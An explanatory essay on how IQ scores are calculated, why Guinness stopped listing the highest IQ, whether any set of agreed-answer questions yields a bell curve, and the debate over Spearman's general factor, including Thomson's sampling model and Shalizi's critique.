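# Can an IQ-style test be built for the smartest humans or machines?

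## What is an IQ score?

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, measures how well a person did on a set of mental tasks compared with other people of about the same age. The average is 100 by definition, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Psychologists use IQ scores to diagnose intellectual disability, follow cognitive decline and help place children in school programmes. An IQ is a rank among people, not an amount like a mass in kilograms, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Whether anyone could meaningfully rank the ablest person alive, or a machine abler than any person, depends a good deal on how testers calculate the score, and they have used two different methods.

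### Mental age and the ratio IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet published the first modern intelligence test in 1905. France had recently made schooling compulsory, and Binet wanted a way to find the children who could not keep up. He soon began to sort his tasks by age, trying them on some 200 children between 3 and 15 and noting what share of each age group passed. He assigned a task to age 7, for example, if roughly two thirds to three quarters of 7-year-olds passed it, and he dropped tasks on which older children did hardly better than younger ones. His last version, from 1911, had 54 tasks, such as pointing to the nose, eyes and mouth (age 3), counting from 20 down to 0 (age 8), and giving three differences between a president and a king (adults).

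IQ scores rest on the observation that questions differ systematically in difficulty, and that a tester can measure each question's difficulty by the share of people who get it right. *Binet's Error*, a paper on the logic of intelligence tests, treats this observation as the foundation of the whole field. Difficulty in this sense depends on who tried the question, and testers don't work it out from the question alone.

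A child who gets as far through the tasks as the average 12-year-old has a "mental age" of 12, whatever the birth certificate says. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Binet had simply subtracted one from the other, and Mensa's *What is IQ?*, an introduction by the society for people who score in the top 2 per cent, gives an example of why division works better. An 8-year-old who performs like a 6-year-old and a 6-year-old who performs like a 4-year-old are both two years behind. Division gives 0.75 for the older child and 0.67 for the younger, and when each of them turns ten the older one is indeed likelier to be ahead. Lewis Terman of Stanford University revised Binet's test for American use in 1916, as the Stanford-Binet, and multiplied the result by 100 to get rid of the decimals:

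ratio IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

So a child of 8 who performs like an average 12-year-old has a ratio IQ of 12 ÷ 8 × 100 = 150.

The formula fails for adults because average performance on these tests stops rising somewhere in the teens. Mensa gives the example of a 60-year-old man with the mental abilities of an average 90-year-old. The formula gives him an IQ of 150, although performing like an average 90-year-old is not a sign of high ability at 60.

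The Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone examined this problem more carefully in *The Mental Age Concept* (1926). Under the usual definition, a score's mental age is the age at which that score is average. Suppose average performance stops rising at 16 and stays level through 40. Then the average adult score has a mental age of 16, 40 and every age in between. A score well above the adult average has no mental age, because it is not the average at any age. Thurstone also considered the reverse definition, in which mental age is the average age of the people who make a given score. For adults, that figure depends on how many people of each age the tester recruited.

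Terman worked around this by counting everyone over 16 as exactly 16, so an 18-year-old and a 60-year-old who both had a mental age of 12 would both get an IQ of 75. This is workable for adults below the average. For those above it, Terman added months of mental age for tasks passed at a level he labelled "superior adult", but those months no longer matched the typical performance of any age group. This makes the ratio IQ nearly useless for ranking very able adults, because there is no meaningful mental age to divide.

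### The deviation IQ

Thurstone wanted to replace mental age with a person's standing among people of the same age, given either as a percentile (the percentage of them who do worse) or in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread. David Wechsler, an American psychologist, used a score of this kind in the test he published in 1939, and the major tests have since done the same. Psychologists call it the deviation IQ, although it is no longer a quotient.

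Suppose a woman of 30 takes a test of 60 questions and her answers match the answer key on 47 of them. Her raw score of 47 means nothing on its own, since the questions may have been easy or hard. The publisher therefore compares it with the scores of her age group in a norm sample, a group of people chosen to resemble the population, who have already taken the same test. If 84 in 100 of her age group scored lower than 47, her rank is 84. The publisher then finds the point on a bell curve (the "normal distribution", high in the middle and thin at both ends) that has 84 per cent of the area to its left. This point is one standard deviation above the average. The publisher sets the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so her IQ is 115. Mensa gives 86 per cent for this score, which is a mistake.

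The curve has a fixed shape, so each score corresponds to a rarity, which is the size of the random sample expected to contain one person who scores at least that high.

| Deviation IQ (standard deviation 15) | Share who score lower | Rarity | Same rank at standard deviation 16 | Same rank at standard deviation 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 84.1% | 1 in 6 | 116 | 124 |
| 130 | 97.7% | 1 in 44 | 132 | 148 |
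| 145 | 99.87% | 1 in 741 | 148 | 172 |
| 160 | 99.997% | 1 in 31,574 | 164 | 196 |

These rarities come from the mathematics of the curve. Nobody tested 31,574 people, found the best one and wrote down 160.

The two right-hand columns matter because a standard deviation of 15 is only a convention. Some scales use 16 or 24, according to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, a paper on testing where standardised scales are lacking. American Mensa's *Qualifying Test Scores* gives the society's entry mark as 130 on the Wechsler tests and the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, 132 on older editions of the Stanford-Binet, and 148 on the Cattell test. These marks all stand for about the same rank. A score is therefore nearly useless without the name of the test. One person in 44 would score 148 or higher on Cattell's scale, compared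 with one in 741 on a scale with a standard deviation of 16 and about one in 1,455 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

Old ratio IQs cause more confusion, because they are written the same way as deviation IQs. A 6-year-old who performs like an average 12-year-old has a ratio IQ of 200. Such a child is remarkable, but far less rare than someone with a deviation IQ of 200. A table in *visualising brightness*, a page on a commentator's own site, gives the rarity of that deviation score as one in 76 billion, which is several times the number of people alive.

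An IQ score also depends on the comparison group. By convention, a 22-year-old is compared with people aged 20 to 24, and an 88-year-old with people aged 85 to 89. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, which is about ageing federal judges, proposes a test that would compare every adult with adults of all ages, on the grounds that the usual practice hides the effects of ageing. The same answers could put an 88-year-old above average for their age group but below average for all adults. The age of the norms matters too, because raw scores rose through much of the twentieth century by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. Norms that are thirty years old could therefore inflate a score by about nine points. The textbook chapter *Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient* lists better nutrition and more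 practice with multiple-choice tests among the possible causes of the rise, and leaves open whether people actually became smarter.

### Reliability and validity

A test's reliability is how consistently people get the same scores when they retake it. IQ tests are reliable, though not perfectly. For the WISC-V, a Wechsler test for children, *visualising brightness* reproduces error ranges attributed to the test's technical report. A child who scores 130 has a 95 per cent range of 122 to 135. The range extends further down than up because a very high score is more likely to contain good luck than bad. On the bell curve, about one child in 14 scores at least 122, and about one in 100 scores at least 135. For a score of 150, the range is 141 to 154, or from about one child in 320 to about one in 6,300. So an error of a few points, which matters little near the middle of the scale, leaves a lot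 of doubt about how rare a very high scorer is.

A person's IQ score can also vary with the test used, which adds to the uncertainty. In one group of twelve pupils who each took three well-known children's tests, one child scored 125, 110 and 105.

Validity is how far a score measures what its makers say it measures, and a test can be reliable without being valid. In 1884 the English scientist Francis Galton opened a laboratory that measured the sharpness of visitors' sight and hearing, as part of an attempt to test intelligence. A person's eyesight changes little from one week to the next, so a good eye chart gives almost the same result each time. The chart is reliable, but it is not a valid test of intelligence. In 1890 James McKeen Cattell (no relation to Raymond) took a similar approach, with tasks that mostly measured the speed and accuracy of perception. The results did not predict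 how people did in their studies, as Mensa recounts.

To show that a test is valid, its makers need to check it against something outside the test. Binet used age. Older children are generally more capable, so a good task is one that more of them pass. Later testers often used other tests. In *Gould on the Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objects that testers checked many written tests against the Stanford-Binet and took agreement with it as proof that they measured intelligence, when it proved only that the tests agreed. His logic seems right, but the tests are still valid for ordinary use because their scores also predict school results and, to some degree, job performance. The objection is more serious for tests of the most able people, because age doesn't help in checking a test for exceptional adults, and school marks can't separate people who all got the top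 mark.

### The general factor

The case for summing up a person's mental abilities in a single number goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904, he noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, including subjects that seemed to have little in common. The same pattern appears across mental tests. Although people are better at some things than at others, those with large vocabularies tend to be better than other people at completing visual patterns and repeating long strings of digits backwards.

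Spearman's explanation was that every mental task draws on a general ability, along with narrower abilities that each matter for only a few tasks. The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that statistically accounts for much of the agreement between different tests. It summarizes how scores go together across many people. Its existence does not show that one thing in the brain produces them, and Thurstone later argued for seven separate abilities. Many psychologists now use a hierarchy in which *g* sits above a handful of broad abilities and dozens of narrow ones.

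Test makers still rely on the pattern. *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition* (Canivez, 2010) describes the 2008 edition of Wechsler's adult test, which has 15 parts, including vocabulary, arithmetic, visual puzzles and memory for digits. The test gives a composite score for general ability as well as scores for particular areas. The same pattern lets American Mensa accept around 200 different tests as evidence of the same rank. For many years it also accepted the SAT, the American college entrance exam, but it doesn't accept results from after January 1994 because it believes the later versions no longer track IQ.

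People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but this tendency may not determine which of two people at the top ranks higher. The best mathematician in a country is probably good with words too, but not necessarily the best, so whether she ranks above the best novelist depends on how the tester weights the parts of the test.

### Questions, an answer key and a group

Binet once invited three teachers to his laboratory to each judge the intelligence of five children they had never met. They could use any method they liked. All three asked questions, and their verdicts hardly agreed. Some questions would have made sense only to pupils of one particular school. One teacher gave two children different marks for the same answer because she had already decided that one was cleverer. Another judged all five against a bright child she knew.

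Between them, the teachers had encountered the three things any test of this sort needs: questions that suit the people taking it, a reliable answer key, and a comparison group. Published tests meet these needs well enough for most people, but each is harder to meet for an exceptional test-taker.

A test for the smartest people needs questions they find hard, and a question's difficulty is measured by the share of people who solve it. If nobody in the norm sample solved a question, it may be very hard, or badly worded, or have no answer. The answer key contains only what its writers know or can check, so a test-taker who understands a question better than they do can lose marks for it. The norm sample is also too small. Terman's revision drew on about 2,300 people, and a random group of that size would contain about three people rare enough for a score of 145 and most likely nobody rare enough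 for 160. A machine has no age group to be compared with.

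## Why did Guinness World Records drop its highest-IQ category?

The *Guinness Book of Records*, now *Guinness World Records*, began in 1955 as a brewery's book for settling arguments in pubs. For some years, its editors named the cleverest person in the world and gave that person's IQ. They stopped around 1990. In a surviving letter from the time, the editor who made the decision gave rather different reasons from the usual explanation, which is that Guinness thought IQ tests too unreliable to name one record holder.

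### The people in the book

The best-known holder of the record is Marilyn vos Savant, an American magazine columnist whom Guinness listed with an IQ of 228. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Marilyn vos Savant*, Guinness obtained two scores for her in 1985 from the Mega Society, a club for people who outscore all but one in a million. The first came from a Stanford-Binet test she took in September 1956, just after her tenth birthday. The second came from the Mega Test, a set of 48 puzzles that Ronald Hoeflin, an amateur test-maker in New York, wrote for exceptional adults. She solved 46, and Hoeflin converted that score to an IQ of 186.

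Guinness had named other people before her. Kim Ung-yong, a South Korean child prodigy, is usually credited with an IQ of 210, although Warne's *Who Is Kim Ung-yong?* (2026) notes that the Korean press of the time put it at "over 200". Kim became famous as a small child for solving calculus problems on Japanese television, but that wasn't an IQ test. He is also said to have spent long periods abroad. Wikipedia's *Kim Ung-yong* disputes this, citing immigration records and an interview in which his father said that the boy went to Japan once, for a television show, and studied at home for ten years. The same article cites the 1978 edition of the record book. If that edition did list Kim, then Riot IQ, the test-selling company where Warne is chief scientist, is wrong to state on another of its pages that Guinness had the category only from 1986 to 1989.

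There may have been other record holders. A post on a high-IQ society's website, *Another highest IQ man in the world in 1984*, reports that the 1984 Japanese edition listed Christopher Harding and Wolfgang Lenzen as joint holders, both with an IQ of 197. The post is weak evidence, but it gives the page number and the name of the test, so the claim is easy to check.

In the 1989 edition, vos Savant shared the entry with Keith Raniere and "Eric Hart", who had also taken the Mega Test. Hart was a false name used by Christopher Langan, a bouncer on Long Island. Langan had first taken the test under his own name and scored 42, one short of the mark for Hoeflin's one-in-a-million society. He took it again as Hart and scored 47, although Hoeflin had designed the test for a single attempt. Guinness had therefore listed a false name on the strength of a second attempt. At least one fellow member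 didn't realize that Langan and Hart were the same person. In February 1989, Hoeflin's journal, Noesis (1989), carried a letter complaining that both men had grumbled about lack of space and should now do something about it.

### Where 228 came from

The 228 is a ratio IQ, and sources disagree by a month about the mental age behind it. Dolan (2026), in *What is the highest IQ ever recorded?*, gives 22 years and 10 months, while a psychology textbook from Macmillan gives 22 years and 11 months. The division favours Dolan's version, if the examiner counted her age as exactly ten years:

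- 22 years 10 months is 274 months, and 274 ÷ 120 × 100 = 228.3
- 22 years 11 months is 275 months, and 275 ÷ 120 × 100 = 229.2

According to the Macmillan textbook, she answered every question correctly. That would make her mental age the highest the test could award, so the figure of 228 reflects the test's upper limit. The figure also depends heavily on her exact age when she took the test. With the same answers, the formula would have produced 254 on her ninth birthday and 208 on her eleventh.

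Her mental age of nearly 23 includes extra months that Terman and his successors credited for "superior adult" tasks, so it doesn't mean that she performed like an average person of that age. Her result was still extraordinary for a child of ten.

Readers of a record book would naturally have taken 228 for a modern score, a rank among people. On the Stanford-Binet's later scale, with a standard deviation of 16, the sum is simple:

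(228 − 100) ÷ 16 = 8 standard deviations above the average

The share of a bell curve that lies beyond 8 standard deviations is about 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one person in 1.6 quadrillion. That many people would be roughly 200,000 times the number alive. The psychologist Andrew Colman did the same calculation in *The Skeptic* in the 1990s with a standard deviation of 15. Dolan reports that Colman got 8.53 standard deviations, which is rarer than one in 100 quadrillion. Changing the standard deviation from 16 points to 15 makes the same score more than eighty times rarer.

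First place among 8 billion people corresponds to a deviation IQ of about 195 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, and about 201 on a scale with a standard deviation of 16. Nobody can rank above first, so a higher number on either scale can't be a rank among living people.

The Mega Test score doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't support a world record. An IQ of 186 with a standard deviation of 16 is about 5.4 standard deviations above average, or one person in 30 million. In a world of 5 billion, roughly the population when Guinness listed her, about 170 people should have been at or above that level. Langan, under the name Hart, had also solved one more puzzle than she had. The 197 for Harding and Lenzen works out at one person in 2.7 billion, or about two people in the world of 1984. That matches the number of names in the entry, but nobody had tested the rest of the world's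 4.8 billion people.

### The editor's letter

Sources differ on when vos Savant's listing began. Warne's *Who Is Marilyn vos Savant?* gives 1985 to 1989, while BBC Science Focus' *This is the highest IQ recorded in the world in 2026* and Mental Floss' *What Is the Highest IQ Ever Recorded?* give 1986 to 1989. Both ranges probably describe the same books, because each edition likely carries the following year's date. The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting a record for complaining about records* describes performers promoting the 1989 edition in October 1988. An edition dated 1986 would likewise have gone on sale in 1985, the year Guinness obtained her scores.

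The same habit explains why the category's end is dated 1990, although the book's editor, Donald McFarlan, decided to drop it in 1989. He told Hoeflin of the decision in a letter dated 24 May 1989, the week after Hoeflin had sent him news of the Mega Test. That was in time for the edition dated 1990, which Sterling, the American publisher, brought out that year as the *1990 Guinness book of world records* (1989). Hoeflin printed the letter in Noesis (1990) after a German reader asked why the entry had vanished from the last two German editions.

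McFarlan's first objection was that an entry for the highest IQ implies that its holder is the most intelligent person in the world, which he called "invidious". He also didn't think Guinness could make valid comparisons, unlike when timing someone on a racetrack, because there are many different IQ tests and the differences between people at the top are so minute. He added that the book was "not in a position to monitor" the record. He wrote that he had nothing against IQ tests and wasn't "anti-elitist", though he expected to be accused of it.

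Dolan, BBC Science Focus, Mental Floss and Warne all give unreliability as the reason, but none of them quotes anyone at Guinness, and the word "unreliable" isn't in the letter. It is a fair paraphrase of the point about minute differences, since a test can't separate two people whose scores differ by less than its error. But it leaves out the other objections. Even with a perfectly reliable test, McFarlan could have found it invidious to call the top scorer the most intelligent person alive, which is an objection about validity, or perhaps tact.

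Neither of Guinness's own histories of abandoned records, Glenday's *60 years on, the categories that Guinness World Records no longer monitors* and Newman's (2024) *Rested Guinness World Records titles and why we no longer monitor them*, mentions IQ, though Guinness may have explained the decision publicly elsewhere. The remaining evidence is a private letter that Hoeflin reprinted. Hoeflin had an interest in the entry, which was good publicity for his test, so he had little to gain by inventing a letter that ended it.

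Hoeflin linked the decision to the retirement of the previous editor, Norris McWhirter. The change of editor may have contributed, but it doesn't seem enough to explain the decision, because McWhirter edited the book through 1986, according to Time, and the category lasted a couple of editions longer.

### What a record needs

McFarlan's stopwatch comparison is a good place to start because Guinness is strict about procedure. Smithsonian Magazine's *World's Unlikeliest Bestseller* describes some of the rules. Karate experts must all break the same-sized brick, and each record attempt needs two witnesses and press coverage. Guinness once revoked a man's record for swimming 1,864 miles down the Missouri and Mississippi rivers because he had worn swim fins.

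The highest-IQ category had no standard test. Vos Savant scored 228 on a test in childhood and 186 on puzzles that adults solved at home with no time limit, while Kim's fame came from television. American Mensa can accept many different tests because it only needs to know whether someone is in the top 2 per cent. To identify the top scorer, Guinness would have needed different tests to give consistent results at the extreme top of the scale, where data is scarcest.

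Repeating the measurement is also difficult. Vos Savant was tested at age ten and can't retake the test at that age. Adults can retake a test, but they may remember the puzzles or go on thinking about them, and Langan scored five points higher on his second attempt. Even the best commercial tests have error ranges far too wide to separate claimants who are a point or two apart.

The claimants' scores weren't comparable either, since Guinness was setting ratio IQs from childhood beside deviation IQs from adult tests. A deeper problem with treating IQs as records is that an IQ depends on how many other people would score lower, including the billions who have never taken the test. A sprint record also covers only people who have raced, but a time of 9.6 seconds means the same thing however many people have run.

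Guinness could have avoided this by recording the highest raw score on one named test, taken under supervision at a fixed age. That record would have been legitimate but dull, because everyone who got full marks, as vos Savant apparently did at ten, would have shared it.

Someone also has to judge the claim. For vos Savant's scores, Guinness relied on a society whose own members were competing for the title, and the Hart entry shows how little anyone checked. Guinness has closed other categories because it couldn't judge them, and Newman gives two musical examples. Thomas Scholl set the record for the fastest yodel in 1992, with 12 tones in a second, before Guinness decided that yodelling was too subjective to measure. It also dropped the fastest violinist category because nobody could tell whether every note was right, even with the recording slowed down.

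Records that only require counting have survived much better. The first new edition after McFarlan's letter had an entry for most attempts at a driving test, which went to a woman from Hayes who passed on her 48th try, as the Los Angeles Times' *Guinness Brews New Record Book* reported in October 1989. Guinness also has an IQ-related record again. In February 2026 it recognised the most people to sign up for an IQ test in one month, 61,980 in Riyadh, which BBC Science Focus mentions beside the old category. Officials can check this record from a list of sign-ups, without looking at any scores.

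### Later claims to the title

Other organisations have awarded the title since Guinness dropped it. The figure most often in the news is 276, for YoungHoon Kim, a South Korean who is not reported to be related to the earlier record holder. Song (2024), in *South Korean recognized as person with world’s highest IQ*, attributes the recognition to the World Mind Sports Council, which organises the World Memory Championships. The Asia Business Daily's *The Person with the Highest IQ in History is Korean* adds a certificate from the Korea Records Institute and first place in the World Genius Directory, a private list. None of this recognition comes from Guinness, but it is easily mistaken for a Guinness record. An essay on the record book for WBUR (2025), for example, gives 276 as the highest IQ ever recorded. Vice, in a sceptical profile, points out that Kim is far from the first man to claim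 the title.

The Asia Business Daily names the mathematician Terence Tao as the previous record holder, at 230. Researchers extrapolated an IQ of 220 to 230 from how rare his score at age eight was, 760 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, but he never took a test that gave him that IQ. Dolan quotes Tao as saying that the test is "extremely noisy at these scales" and that "greater than 175" would be more realistic. The evidence for the IQ of William James Sidis, an American prodigy who died in 1944, is even weaker. The writer Abraham Sperling reported that Sidis's sister told him a psychologist had put her brother's IQ between 250 and 300.

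Some of these numbers may come from scales with a larger standard deviation, but that wouldn't fully explain a score of 276. Even with a standard deviation of 24, the largest in common use, the top scorer among 8 billion people would have an IQ of about 252.

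## Can any set of questions with agreed answers produce a bell curve?

Any set of questions with agreed answers can produce a bell curve, as long as there are enough questions to stop most people from tying. Norming, the procedure that turns raw scores into IQs, uses only how people rank, so it works the same way on logic puzzles, football trivia or coin tosses. Psychologists know this, and they use other evidence to argue that IQ tests measure something real.

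### From raw scores to a curve

Anyone with some questions and some willing test-takers can norm a test, as Hoeflin did with the Mega Test. In its simplest form the procedure has four steps:

1. Write the questions and fix an answer key.
2. Count how many of each person's answers match the key. This is the raw score.
3. Rank the n people from the bottom, so that the lowest scorer has rank R = 1 and the highest has R = n. People who tie share the average of their ranks.
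4. Convert each rank to an IQ:

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹((R − 0.5)/n)

The fraction (R − 0.5)/n is roughly the share of the group that scored lower. The function Φ⁻¹ uses the bell curve to convert that share into a number of standard deviations from the average (0.84 becomes about 1). Subtracting 0.5 from the rank keeps the top scorer's share just below 1, because a share of exactly 1 would give an infinite IQ.

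Suppose 20 people each answer 60 questions in a pub quiz. The winner beats 19 people, and counting the winner as half a person gives a share of 19.5/20 = 0.975. On a bell curve, that is 1.96 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 129. The runner-up gets 122 and the person in last place gets 71. These IQs depend on people's ranks and not on the gaps between their scores, so the winner gets 129 whether the top two scores are 58 and 31 or 32 and 31.

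The winner's IQ does depend on the size of the crowd. Here is what happens if the same person gives the same answers and comes first in larger quizzes:

| People in the quiz | Share below the winner | Standard deviations above average | Winner's IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.975 | 1.96 | 129 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 2.58 | 139 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 3.29 | 149 |

The winner gains 20 points without knowing anything more. Coming first among 1,000 people is usually harder than coming first among 20, but the winner would gain the same 20 points if the extra 980 people were toddlers. The higher number can therefore be informative only if the extra people are a fair sample of the population.

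The questions don't even have to test anything. Suppose a large crowd answers 48 true-or-false questions by tossing coins, because nobody there can read the language they're written in. The average raw score will be 48 × ½ = 24, with a standard deviation of √(48 × ½ × ½), or about 3.5. About 3 people in 100 will get 31 or more right, and the formula turns a raw score of 31 into an IQ of 130. In a crowd of 1,000, the luckiest person will probably get about 35 right and have an IQ of around 149. If everyone takes the test again, the people who scored 130 will average about 100, because the second tosses don't depend on the first.

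Raw scores from coin tosses already form something close to a bell curve, but the formula would impose one whatever their shape. If half the crowd were experts and half were beginners, their raw scores would form two humps, and norming would turn them into a single bell. By contrast, researchers measured height in centimetres first and then found that the heights of adults of one sex roughly follow a bell curve. They could have found another shape, as economists do with wealth. Testers choose the bell shape of IQ scores when they score the test, so the shape isn't evidence of what the test measures.

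### The answer key records agreement

Norming doesn't check whether the answer key is correct either. A typical test question asks for the next number in the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The expected answer is 32, because each number is double the one before.

There is also a good case for 31. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line (a chord), the chords divide the inside of the circle into regions. One point gives 1 region, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give 31, as long as no three chords cross at the same spot. The circle starts as a single region, each chord adds one, and each crossing adds another. Six points have 15 pairs, each joined by a chord, and 15 sets of four points, each producing one crossing. The total is therefore 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

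Any number can follow 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, because some formula will fit those five numbers and any sixth. Most people would defend 32 as the simplest answer, which is reasonable, but simplicity wasn't part of the question. The answer key reflects the way that both the test's writers and most people who take it see the series. Someone who answers 31 after thinking about circles loses the mark, just like someone who can't double 16.

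For most questions on a published test, the agreed answer is correct. But norming doesn't detect the exceptions. Even if the publisher misprinted the whole key, norming would still produce an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

### What a coin-toss test would fail

Defenders of IQ tests can accept all of this, because they don't rely on the curve. They point to several checks that IQ tests pass and a coin-toss test would fail.

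One is to test the same people again. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies that did this, with 87,408 participants. For people tested at 20 and again five years later, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76, where 1 means they line up perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. At that correlation, people who score 130 at 20 should average about 123 five years later (100 + 0.76 × 30), while the coin-tossers should fall back to an average of 100.

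Some of the agreement lasts for decades. The Scottish Mental Surveys tested children at age 11, and their scores correlated at 0.67 with their scores 59 years later and at 0.54 after 79 years. Scores from early childhood are much less stable, which is another reason to be wary of records based on them.

Stability rules out luck as the main explanation for the scores, but a quiz on football would pass this check too.

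A stronger check is whether people who do well on one test also do well on others with quite different questions. They do, as Spearman found with school subjects. The Edinburgh psychologist Ian Deary estimates that the general factor accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores across a varied set of tests. Football knowledge probably wouldn't correlate nearly as well with the ability to repeat digits backwards.

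Spearman's explanation also made a prediction that could have failed. Written as a formula, his explanation of why tests correlate is:

score = loading × *g* + specific ability + luck

The loading is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the test draws on the general factor. If the specific abilities are unrelated to one another, then the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings. Take four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5:

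| | Test 3 (0.6) | Test 4 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (0.8) | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 (0.7) | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The ratio between the columns is 1.2 in both rows. Spearman looked for this pattern in his own data and found it, at least approximately. Results from larger and more varied sets of tests later did not fit the pattern, so psychologists added the narrower abilities that they now place below *g*.

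### Does it matter which questions the tester asks?

If every mental task draws on the same general ability, a tester has a lot of freedom in choosing questions. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) called this the "indifference of the indicator". An indicator is any task that reveals general ability. In his view its surface content doesn't matter, although some tasks are better indicators than others. The defenders' best answer to the pub quiz is to agree that almost any set of demanding questions would work, and to argue that this is because they all partly measure the same thing.

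*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested the idea on 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their relatives and spouses. Each took three batteries (sets of tests) that different groups of psychologists had built, 42 tests in all. The tasks ranged from spelling and mental arithmetic to rotating shapes, and no task appeared in more than one battery. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the pairwise correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

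Their list of loadings also shows that very different tasks can be good indicators of *g*. A task on working out family-tree relationships had the highest loading, at 0.85, followed by the three vocabulary tests, at just over 0.8. Raven's matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles that many people regard as the purest measure of *g*, had a loading of only 0.67, though the participants took a modified version. Wechsler's "Information" test of general knowledge had a loading of 0.75. People who do well in a good general-knowledge quiz may therefore well be cleverer than average, but a bell curve of quiz scores isn't evidence that the quiz measures intelligence.

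These near-perfect correlations are between general factors in a statistical model that removes luck and the abilities specific to each test. People's actual scores on different tests correlate less strongly. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the general factor accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability, and they warn against treating the rest as noise.

The finding has held up in other groups, with one exception. *Still just 1 g*, a follow-up from 2008, applied the same method to five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations between the general factors were at least 0.95, except for those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was 0.77. That test has only four parts, all of them similar pattern puzzles. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (Floyd, 2013) also found strong correlations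 for children's tests, in five samples of 83 to 200 children and adolescents. The choice of questions seems to matter little unless the questions are all alike.

### School, work and health

The defenders' last argument is that the scores predict things outside the test. Kaufman (2012) compared a general factor from cognitive tests with one from tests of reading, writing and mathematics, using two American samples of 2,520 and 4,969 young people. The two factors had an impressive average correlation of 0.83, but school tests are also sets of questions with answer keys, so this is partly a case of tests predicting other tests.

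Outcomes that aren't marked against an answer key are better evidence. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020) note that test scores are associated with people's later social and economic position, health and length of life. Lubinski (2025) describes them as valid indicators of future performance in learning and at work. A coin-toss test would predict none of these outcomes. The associations don't show that the ability causes the outcomes, though, and childhood circumstances could contribute to both.

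Together, the checks make it very hard to argue that IQ tests measure nothing. The remaining dispute is whether the tests measure a single ability, and two critics of Spearman's explanation have argued that his evidence can't show that they do.

### Thomson's sampling model

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed with dice experiments, published in 1916, that tests can correlate in Spearman's pattern without any general ability. In the later version of his model, the mind has very many small, independent elements, which he called "bonds". A bond might be an inherited trait, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought. Each test draws on some of these bonds, and two tests correlate because they happen to share some.

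Suppose there are N bonds of equal importance, and that one test draws on a share p₁ of them and another on a share p₂, chosen at random. The expected overlap is p₁ × p₂ × N bonds. Dividing it by the geometric mean of the two tests' sizes gives the expected correlation:

p₁p₂N ÷ √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁ × p₂)

So a test that draws on 64 per cent of the bonds should correlate at √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40 with one that draws on 25 per cent. Spearman's model gives the same answer for tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5. With shares of 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, Thomson's model reproduces every number in the table of four tests above, so nobody could tell from those correlations which model was true.

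In Thomson's model, a test's expected loading on the general factor is the square root of its share of the bonds, whatever other tests are in the battery, so different batteries that draw widely on the same pool of bonds should have almost the same general factor. The correlations of 0.99 between general factors from different batteries are strong evidence that the batteries share something, but they don't show whether it is one ability or the total of thousands.

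Tredoux (2025), who defends Spearman, replies that Thomson's model still contains a general factor. If any bond can help with any test, then each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the model has only divided *g* into parts. He also objects that hard problems often require steps in the right order, so having more bonds at work wouldn't be enough to solve them. Thomson himself wavered, writing in his obituary of Spearman that "probably there is a general factor of intelligence", though he expected it to be non-physical. In a 1950 edition of his textbook he compared factors to a cost-of-living index, but he removed that passage a year later.

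Tredoux's first point seems right. A total of many independent abilities can still be worth measuring, just as a household's wealth is worth measuring even though it combines a house, a car and some savings. But whether *g* is a single ability or a total matters to anyone who wants to name the smartest person alive. There is a fact about who has the most of a single ability, but two people with quite different abilities can have the same total. Which of them scores higher on a particular test then depends on the abilities it uses.

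### Shalizi on factor analysis

The statistician Cosma Shalizi revived Thomson's argument in a long blog essay, *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), which criticizes factor analysis, the method psychologists use to extract *g*. Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations between tests and looks for a weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the table as possible. Shalizi points out that if all the correlations are positive, there must be a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading. Finding one therefore adds nothing to the observation that the tests correlate positively.

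The size of the factor isn't automatic, but Shalizi argues that it is unsurprising. He generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times, and a single factor described 47 per cent of the variation on average, about as much as Deary reports for real tests. The comparison slightly favours Shalizi's argument, because the figure fell to 43 per cent with six imaginary tests, and real batteries usually have more than six parts.

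Shalizi also built a version of Thomson's model on a computer. It had 11 tests, the number in an older edition of Wechsler's adult test, and 2,766 independent abilities. Of these, 500 formed a common pool and the rest each belonged to one test. Only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests. He generated scores for 1,000 simulated people, and factor analysis found a general factor that described 48 per cent of the variation, although the model contained no general ability. By a standard statistical check, one factor was enough to explain the correlations. Across a thousand repetitions, the general factor described an average of 29 per cent of the variation.

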